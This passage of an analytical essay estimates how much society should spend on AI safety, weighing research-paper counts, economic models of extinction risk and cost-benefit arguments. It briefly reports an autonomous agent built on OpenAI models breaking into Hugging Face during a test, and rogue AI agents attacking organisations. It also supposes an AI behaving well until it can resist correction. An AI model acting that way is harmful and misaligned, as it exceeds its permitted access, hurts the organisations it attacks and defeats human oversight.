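McAleese also fitted a curve to the data and found that technical staff grew by 21% a year. This figure understates growth because McAleese assumed that every organisation had had its present number of staff since it was founded, which inflates the early totals. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One reader guessed from other data that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30–40% a year. If both rates were right, safety researchers would be a shrinking share of AI researchers, but neither rate is reliable enough to support that conclusion.

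### The safety share of research papers

Publications can be used to measure the field regardless of where people work. In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading machine-learning conferences. They used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, which they defined as work on misaligned or dangerous advanced models; truthfulness and reliability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

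| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of conference papers on safety rose about 25-fold in seven years, mostly after 2023. The conferences were also growing quickly, so the number of safety papers rose even more, from 9 to 999.

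A language model that classifies papers from their abstracts alone will make mistakes, but random mistakes can't explain this trend. In 2019 it labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety work. Even if all nine were errors, it mislabelled about one paper in 300. At that rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety work in 2026 would be errors.

A more serious possibility is that some of the growth comes from researchers describing similar work differently. Abstracts partly serve to advertise papers, so they had a reason to mention safety once it became a respected topic. Researchers who would have presented a paper on robust image classifiers as ordinary engineering in 2019 might now open it with the dangers of advanced AI. Safety research is also harder to separate from other work now, because far more papers deal with the behaviour of language models, where safety, reliability and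 product quality overlap. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, involves all three.

The conference figures also omit much safety research that appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and policy work rarely goes to machine-learning conferences. The classification did not account for how much each paper might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. It measures how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, which is a narrower question than how much useful safety work exists.

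The researchers also looked for links between safety papers and a list of dedicated safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links for 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. Most of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside the organisations that specialise in the subject. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change this conclusion.

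This explains how safety papers could increase fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025 while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled, since the two figures cover different populations. Lists of grants and safety organisations will also miss some of the effort, because many of these authors draw ordinary academic or company salaries that no one records as safety spending. How far the totals for money and people understate the effort depends on whether these authors' work reduces the risk or mainly describes other research in safety terms.

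### Safety money and AI investment

People who think AI safety is underfunded often compare it with investment in AI. The largest technology companies' capital spending (what they pay for data centres, chips and other lasting equipment) runs to hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. If the total were $500 billion, a round number for illustration, it would be about 270 times what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety that year. Their giving would equal less than 0.4% of the investment. Adding the British and American institutes would barely change this.

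The AZB's news article *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses above $12 billion, but doesn't identify its source for the figure. That is more than twenty times the philanthropic total for the same year, although it includes Anthropic's own safety research.

The ratio is most useful for understanding competition for people and equipment. Safety organisations hire from the same pool of engineers as AI companies and rent the same chips, so when the industry's budgets grow, each safety dollar may buy less. Coefficient Giving describes recruits who could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, described the same problem to Congress when he explained why the American testing centre needs more money. A safety budget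 that keeps up with inflation but not with AI industry salaries can end up paying for fewer people.

Philanthropic giving roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026 on Manifund's figures, so it rose relative to AI investment unless investment grew at least as fast. A rise is a better sign than a fall, but a weak one while so much of the 2026 money is a forecast.

The ratio of safety funding to capital spending is poor evidence about the right level of spending. Capital spending pays for buildings and machines that companies will use for years, most of them to serve customers, while safety money goes largely to salaries. Capital spending is also expected to earn a return, so it attracts lenders and shareholders who would never make a grant. The ratio therefore reflects how expensive data centres are as much as how little people care about safety. Safety's share of accepted papers is 8.3%, more than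 twenty times its share in the illustration with dollars.

The ratio can also change when the danger barely does. If the companies doubled their data centres to serve twice as many customers with the same models, the ratio would halve. But the chance that someone uses those models to build a weapon might rise only slightly, and a method for removing dangerous knowledge from them would cost no more to develop. Conversely, a discovery that made training ten times cheaper could put dangerous abilities within reach of many more groups while investment stayed the same or even fell. A safety budget tied to the industry's spending would then fail to grow when more safety work was needed.

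## How much would be right if AI threatens human survival?

Deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction requires a price for human lives, and governments already use one. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million to judge safety rules. Airbags cost much less than that per life saved. The newsletter Platypus Economics estimates that they cost $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million a life.

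In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones applied the same price to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He wrote the paper as an economist at Stanford and later went on leave to work at Anthropic.

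### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of several years, AI may kill everyone. This can happen only once, and its probability, δ(x), falls as people spend more. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V. The person chooses the x that maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

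Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings, and β makes later benefits count slightly less than present ones. At the best division, moving another dollar from consumption to safety would lose as much satisfaction now as it gains in expected future life. Jones rearranges this into a condition on s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s ÷ (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life ÷ yearly consumption)

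The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries numbers he considers low. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades and an elasticity of 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk to 0.9999%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

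The condition multiplies three inputs, so an error in any of them changes the answer roughly in proportion. Published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than 100. Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that such models assume the harm, although a superintelligence with alien goals might gain more by trading with people than by destroying them.

### The full calibration and its results

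The elasticity should change as spending grows, so Jones replaces the fixed 0.01 with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Jones sets the risk with no spending, δ₀, at 1%, and the share of it that money could ever remove, φ, at one half. He chooses the effectiveness of spending, α, so that a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. That lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to his slides for an August 2025 talk. A second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%.

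Jones assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that benefits lose 1% of their value for each year of delay. Someone who is 40 today would have 30 years left by then, so he reduces the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. He also assumes that each cut in consumption hurts more than the last, and he gives no weight to people not yet born.

With these numbers, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

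| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
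| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Optimal spending rises less than proportionally with the risk, growing by 47% when the risk doubles. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the remaining removable risk, so one extra year's worth would offset a doubling. Spread over ten years, that would add ten percentage points to the share of GDP spent each year. The optimal increase is 7.4 points because people who have already given up much of their consumption are less willing to give up more.

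Suppose the danger from AI doubled and safety spending rose by half. That increase would be about right on Jones's curve, but too small if returns are logarithmic, because the budget should then double. Applying the test of change precisely would require knowing which of the two better describes safety work.

More effective methods can lower optimal spending. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of half, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because a smaller budget already removes most of that risk.

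Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing at random a risk from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and optimal spending was zero in only 13% of runs.

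### When the right amount is zero

Under Jones's rule, the best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates (0.5 at baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). The baseline product is 3. It drops below 1 if money is only a fifth as effective, if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

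This rule shouldn't include the number of years. Ten years of spending removes more risk than one year but also costs ten times as much. Jones's full model includes the extra safety but not the extra cost, because it compares the consumption lost in a single year with the value of a life. By his own figures, removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP, yet the baseline plan costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk. Per person, the plan costs about $134,000 and lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 even at $10 million a life.

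With the cost of all ten years included, the first dollar at baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget falls to zero. It is also zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it is about 5% of GDP a year, and it would be zero in most of the simulations. If only people alive today count, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk over the coming decade exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the median answer AI researchers gave for a much longer period, the best budget would be about 8% of GDP a year.

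The simpler estimate of 1.8% needs the same correction. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at $10 million, the justified spending is $1,000 per person in total. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption. For 340 million Americans, it comes to $34 billion a year, roughly eighteen times what the main philanthropic funders expect to give worldwide in 2026.

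Jones concluded in the published version that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. With the costs corrected, his baseline assumptions don't support this. In a more cautious statement quoted by Quality Digest, he said he couldn't give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may still be true, depending on how much risk the next few billion dollars would remove.

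### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion without modelling the whole economy. They ask whether the American government should fund a particular list of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate a 17% chance that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI will cause one this century. If the danger is the same every decade, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

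They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

1. At least five ninths of humanity would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
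3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

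A government that already uses cost-benefit analysis for road safety and pollution would have to change little to accept this argument. The argument also leaves out benefits to other countries. A measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

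The calculation supports spending on catastrophes in general more than spending on AI, because most of the money would go elsewhere. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $176 billion is for pandemic plans and $122 billion is for a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance gets at most $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, so this would have been a tenfold increase. Philanthropists now expect to give more than $1 billion in 2026. Governments still provide little of the funding, but the case for going well beyond today's total has to rest on what additional money could achieve.

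### What the next billion dollars has to achieve

Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Counting only those lives, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 3 in 10 million. That threshold is the same however large the total risk is.

The three assumptions used above fall on both sides of this threshold. On Jones's curve, $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 10 million, which is too little. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 25 in 10 million for each $1 billion. An elasticity of 0.01 implies about 54 in 10 million, if the field spends $1.85 billion a year for ten years against a risk of 1%. None of these figures comes from measuring the effect of safety work. Jones considers a wide range of values because nobody knows the right one, and Shulman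 and Thornley defend theirs as a low bar.

Jones's curve is probably too pessimistic about small budgets. It shows the first billion dollars achieving almost exactly as much as the hundredth, but most fields have cheap opportunities that can be taken first. The curve's shape would be justified if partial progress were nearly worthless, as it might be for methods of controlling a very capable system. It fits poorly with work such as testing models for dangerous abilities or securing them against theft.

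The threshold is also low compared with almost any estimate of the danger. The most sceptical forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. Even if they are right, spending $1 billion is justified if it removes about 1/4,000 of the risk. A $1 billion programme with a 1% chance of removing 1/40 of the risk would meet that threshold. If the risk is 5%, removing about 1/170,000 of it is enough. On present evidence, the next few billion dollars look worth spending even to someone who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, provided the work does more good than harm.

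That condition may not hold. A reader of the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (more than a thousandfold), which discusses Jones's paper, asked how much Jones assumed each dollar would reduce the risk. The reader noted that many people who try to reduce the danger accuse others in the field of increasing it. For example, some safety techniques also make models more capable. If the harmful projects outweigh the useful ones, more money makes things worse, no matter how highly we value a life. This is a strong reason for funders to choose carefully, but it supports a small budget only if they can't tell good projects from bad ones.

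Jones's original figure of 15.8% of American GDP is about $4.6 trillion a year, some 2,500 times what the philanthropic funders expect to give. The most detailed count of the field found 1,100 people. A field that size couldn't spend that much on research, and it couldn't spend even the corrected $34 billion well next year. Estimates of the best long-run budget give little guidance on how quickly to reach it. Large sums are easier to spend on defences than on research, which is why Shulman and Thornley's programme gives far more to wastewater monitoring than to AI safety. Such defences would help against a pandemic that someone designed with AI, but not against an AI system that had escaped human control by other means.

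### Is extinction worth the sum of individual lives?

All these calculations value extinction by adding up the value of each life. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier agrees that society should invest significantly more but doubts that the usual value of a life applies. People pay for airbags to protect themselves and their families, but they may be willing to pay much less to protect everyone at once.

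Chevalier tests this with asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimates that American planetary defence cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance of an asteroid killing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calibration. At $750,000 a life, $1 billion would have to lower the risk by 39 in 10 million to be worth spending. Shulman and Thornley's assumption would fall short of that, but an elasticity of 0.01 would still be enough.

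But government spending may not reflect what citizens want. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do asteroid defence. She suggests that people may struggle to judge very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians to spend more. Countries can also wait for others to pay, and almost all the money for asteroid defence comes from the United States and Europe. The $750,000 figure is therefore better evidence of what governments will pay than of what protection is worth.

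Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that Jones's decision-maker acts on a single probability, while real people may dislike not knowing what the probability is. Someone who plans for the worst plausible risk will spend more than someone who plans for the average, but planning for the worst plausible effect of safety spending will lead them to spend less.

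### The cost of slower AI progress

Covid-19 cost so much because people stopped doing valuable things, and AI could be costly for the same reason. Jones's model leaves out this cost by assuming that safety spending doesn't affect economic growth. Lashkari doubts that safety spending and growth can be separated, since most of the safety measures that a group of AI scientists proposed in 2024 would also affect how AI develops.

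An earlier paper by Jones, summarised in the slides, examines what people could lose if AI is delayed. If AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, someone who gains equally from every 10% rise in income, however rich they already are, should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each further 10% rise adds less to wellbeing than the last, which is more plausible, the limit falls to 2% or lower. But if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases, even someone who cares little for extra wealth should accept a risk of about 25%, because for them dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe.

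According to Shulman and Thornley, about 6.45% of Americans alive today will die of other causes within ten years, or roughly 0.65% a year. If advanced AI would halve that rate as soon as it arrived, a rough calculation suggests that a pause delaying it by one year would lead to about a million more American deaths. To save as many lives, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points, which is a third of a 1% risk but only a thirtieth of a 10% risk.

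The comparison somewhat overstates the case against a pause, because people who die of disease are mostly old and lose fewer years of life than the average victim of extinction would. Cures also take time to reach patients. Still, the comparison is a serious objection to slowing AI when the risk is low. It is a much weaker objection to research, testing and security, which can lower the risk without delaying a cure. A larger safety budget is therefore easier to justify than a pause.

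### Future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all future lives. Nick Bostrom in a 2013 paper and Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice* use this idea to argue that reducing existential risk is extraordinarily important. Humanity could survive for millions of years, so the people alive today may be a tiny fraction of everyone whose existence is at stake.

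Jones tests a very modest version by adding one future generation as large as the present one and valuing each of its lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. This raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the simulations from 8.1% to 18.4%. When the calculation includes all ten years of costs, the same change raises optimal spending from zero to about 5% of GDP a year. If humanity's future is worth a thousand times as much as the lives of people alive today, the corrected equation gives about 60% of GDP.

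Shulman and Thornley believe the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and few voters would accept that. Shulman and Thornley recommend that people who care about the distant future ask governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

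They expect this to achieve almost as much, because returns fall steeply. Suppose that engineered pathogens pose an existential risk of 1% this decade, and that safer laboratories and a monitoring network would each halve it. The first measure a government adopts lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the second by only 0.25. A government using ordinary analysis would already have funded the cheapest and most effective measures. The argument is persuasive if such measures exist. On Jones's curve they don't, and counting even one future generation then raises the justified spending from nothing to 5% of GDP.

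Shulman and Thornley let concern for future people affect the budget only through what present citizens would pay to protect them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild. That is a small sum for a government but close to the total that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

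### Does a dangerous future lower the value of safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for reducing extinction risk for the sake of future generations weakens as the risk rises. *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which each century of human life is worth v and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1% per century but only four at 20%.

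Halving the risk of extinction for this century alone gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Halving the larger risk prevents ten times as much chance of extinction, but the future this saves is only a tenth as long on average, because later centuries remain just as dangerous. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one, but a higher risk still reduces it. If the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the century after that three times as much, and so on, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of this century's value at a risk of 20%, and five times its value at 2%.

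Bostrom and Ord can answer that the danger is temporary. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it may learn to manage its technology and become much safer. Thorstad accepts that this could restore the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries instead, the same cut is worth three. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom, wealth or settlements in space would make humanity safe quickly enough. Advanced AI might do so by helping to prevent other catastrophes, but he leaves that possibility aside because it would need a longer discussion.

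Uncertainty about the future weakens this objection. Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the version with two dangerous centuries should still value the cut at 1.6 centuries or more, sixteen times what the simple model gives. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. It also argues that the constant risk could be much lower than people commonly assume. Sceptics can reply that even 1% needs evidence when the claim concerns thousands of centuries. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that three common errors inflate the value of reducing existential risk. One is overlooking how even a small continuing risk accumulates. If the chance of extinction is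 0.001% every thousand years, humanity has less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years.

The dispute is about the distant future, so it barely affects the calculations that count only people alive now. A continuing risk of 20% per century shortens a 40-year-old's expected remaining life by only about 4%. Thorstad himself accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. For a government that counts only its present citizens, the question is still whether $1 billion of safety work can lower the chance of catastrophe by a few parts in 10 million.

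## Why might safety resources grow as AI spreads?

AI safety could be underfunded today and still have enough money and staff by the time the danger peaks. Philanthropic funding for safety and the share of research papers about it have grown quickly in recent years, and optimists have several reasons to expect more growth. Visible problems with AI may lead voters and officials to demand protection. Richer societies may be willing to give up more consumption to survive. AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves, and companies may pay for some of it because customers want reliable products.

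Whether safety resources would keep pace with the risk depends on what triggers their growth. If they grow only after visible harm, and the first visible harm is a catastrophe, the growth will come too late.

### Visible harm and the response of elites

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety group, asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well without special efforts by people who worried about it. He set out a case for optimism whose basic structure came from Carl Shulman, later the co-author of the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes. It has three steps:

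1. Visible signs will probably come before human-level AI, because performance in fields such as vision, speech and robotics mostly improves smoothly.
2. Elites who see the signs will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids and climate change. Selfishness should help, since their own lives are at risk.
3. The measures will probably be good enough, partly because early AI systems can help to make later ones safe.

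Muehlhauser didn't accept this argument. He gave more than a 10% chance that no visible signs would come first, noted that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and expected their measures to fall short. In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not". The argument also needs all three steps to hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have, the chance that they all hold is 51%.

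The first step now looks largely right. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Lawmakers are paying attention to AI risk too. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that his posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours and that lawmakers of both parties called for action the next day. They were responding to an insider's warning, before AI had killed large numbers of people. Coxon thought incidents had helped as well. In his posts, which Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal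 Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces, he wrote that "warning shots" like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American AI companies to agree to slow down.

Voters' concerns are harder to interpret. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the American midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres, combined in one question, weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Communities across the country also voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The main concerns behind those votes were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes). Politicians who respond to these complaints may not spend anything on preventing loss of control. Public pressure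 can therefore grow as AI spreads but still direct money towards the harms people meet in daily life.

Governments have been much slower to act on AI than to talk about it. A week after Coxon's posts, the Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Bills to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most fields) are still in committee. The heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as safety audits, as largely voluntary.

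Public funding has a similar gap, since the American testing centre's budget has stayed flat for three years. Britain has been quicker, announcing extra money for the AI Security Institute and for investigating rogue AI agents after a year in which such agents had attacked real organisations. The timing fits the optimistic argument but doesn't prove that the attacks caused the increase. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January may also do more than their predecessors.

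A quick response to an incident can fail to address the danger that caused it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it.

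Visible harms are most useful as warnings when small disasters come before large ones. That is likely for cyberattacks and for clumsy attempts by AI agents to escape control. It is much less likely for a pandemic designed with AI, because the first successful attempt could be the worst, or for an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction. And if companies train away the failures that the public can see, elites may conclude that the problem is solved, even though the same methods might not work on more capable systems.

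Expert warnings can partly take the place of visible harm in prompting action, as the reaction to Coxon suggests. So far they have changed what politicians say more than what governments spend. They also can't remove the incentive to wait for others to act first. In July 2026 leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement that society may need the option of more time to develop safeguards. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, they also warned of the competitive pressure on companies that act alone.

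### Wealth and the demand for safety

Economists have a reason to expect more safety spending even without incidents. Giving up a tenth of their income may leave a poor person without heating but hardly affect a rich person, who also has a more comfortable life to lose by dying. People therefore tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer, which makes safety what economists call a luxury. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that standard economic models predict this shift from growth to safety and seem consistent with the data.

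Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this idea to human survival. In their model, the level of technology, A, determines how much society could consume. A planner chooses x, the fraction of this that people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning risky products. Consumption, C, is therefore A × x. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is

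δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly new technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. Another parameter, γ, describes how people value extra consumption. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before.

At first the planner spends nothing on safety. People are poor, so they value extra consumption highly, and the future they could lose is worth less than it will be later. The risk rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give up consumption and keeps to the following balance:

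C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

The left side is the satisfaction gained from a small percentage increase in consumption. The right side is the expected loss from the extra risk, where v is the value of civilisation's future. When γ is above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so v eventually stops growing. The left side keeps shrinking as people get richer, so the two sides can stay equal only if the risk, δ, falls. If γ is 1.5, each doubling of consumption eventually cuts the risk by about 29%. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

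Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5 and the risk today is 0.1% a year. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. But the planner spends nothing on safety for roughly the first 25 years, and the risk keeps rising during that time. The risk then starts to fall, but in the long run by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

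The decades without safety spending are partly an artefact of the formula, in which even the first sacrifice adds only a modest amount of safety. If the first sacrifices were extremely effective, the planner would start earlier, while the risk was still rising. But the simulation also shows a limit of the argument from wealth, since a society can follow the model's best policy and fail the test of change for decades because its safety spending stays at zero while the danger grows.

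#### What the model requires

The fall in risk depends first on the preference parameter γ. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly, and if γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level, so a catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases. A value above 1 is fairly plausible, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomic research.

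The condition on technology is more doubtful for AI. It requires β to be larger than α, so that people can lower the risk by holding their consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. If they did this under the simulation's values (α = 1 and β = 2), a doubling of technology would halve the risk. If α were 2 and β were 1.5, the same doubling would raise the risk by 41% even with all the gains going to safety, and society could prevent a catastrophe only by giving up nearly all consumption. Nobody yet knows whether safety methods can keep up with more capable AI systems, as the condition requires.

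*Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, explains that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied existential risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. This objection has less force against the newer model, in which better technology directly raises the risk if people keep consuming the same share of what it makes possible.

#### Who is the planner?

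The risk eventually falls at any discount rate as long as the other conditions hold, so the planner doesn't have to care much about distant generations. But the planner must count everyone's losses from a catastrophe and be able to make everyone pay to prevent one, and no government or company is in that position.

The result changes greatly if the world consists of 20 equal countries that each decide for themselves. Each country bears the full loss of the consumption it gives up, but lowers the world's risk by only a twentieth as much as if all 20 had done the same. A rough calculation with the simulation's numbers suggests that these countries would start spending on safety about a century later than the planner. By then the risk would be about 1.5% a year, and humanity's chance of long-term survival would have fallen from 65% to under 5%. Each country would still spend more on safety as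 it got richer, but the reassuring conclusion would no longer hold.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse their results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) identifies another way the argument could fail. If powerful AI systems acquire fixed goals before people recognise the danger, people may never take the safety measures they could afford. In May 2026 the Australian Treasury published a minister's lecture on the economics of human extinction, so at least one government has begun to consider the subject. But the minister argued that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards, the opposite of what a good planner would arrange.

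#### Timing

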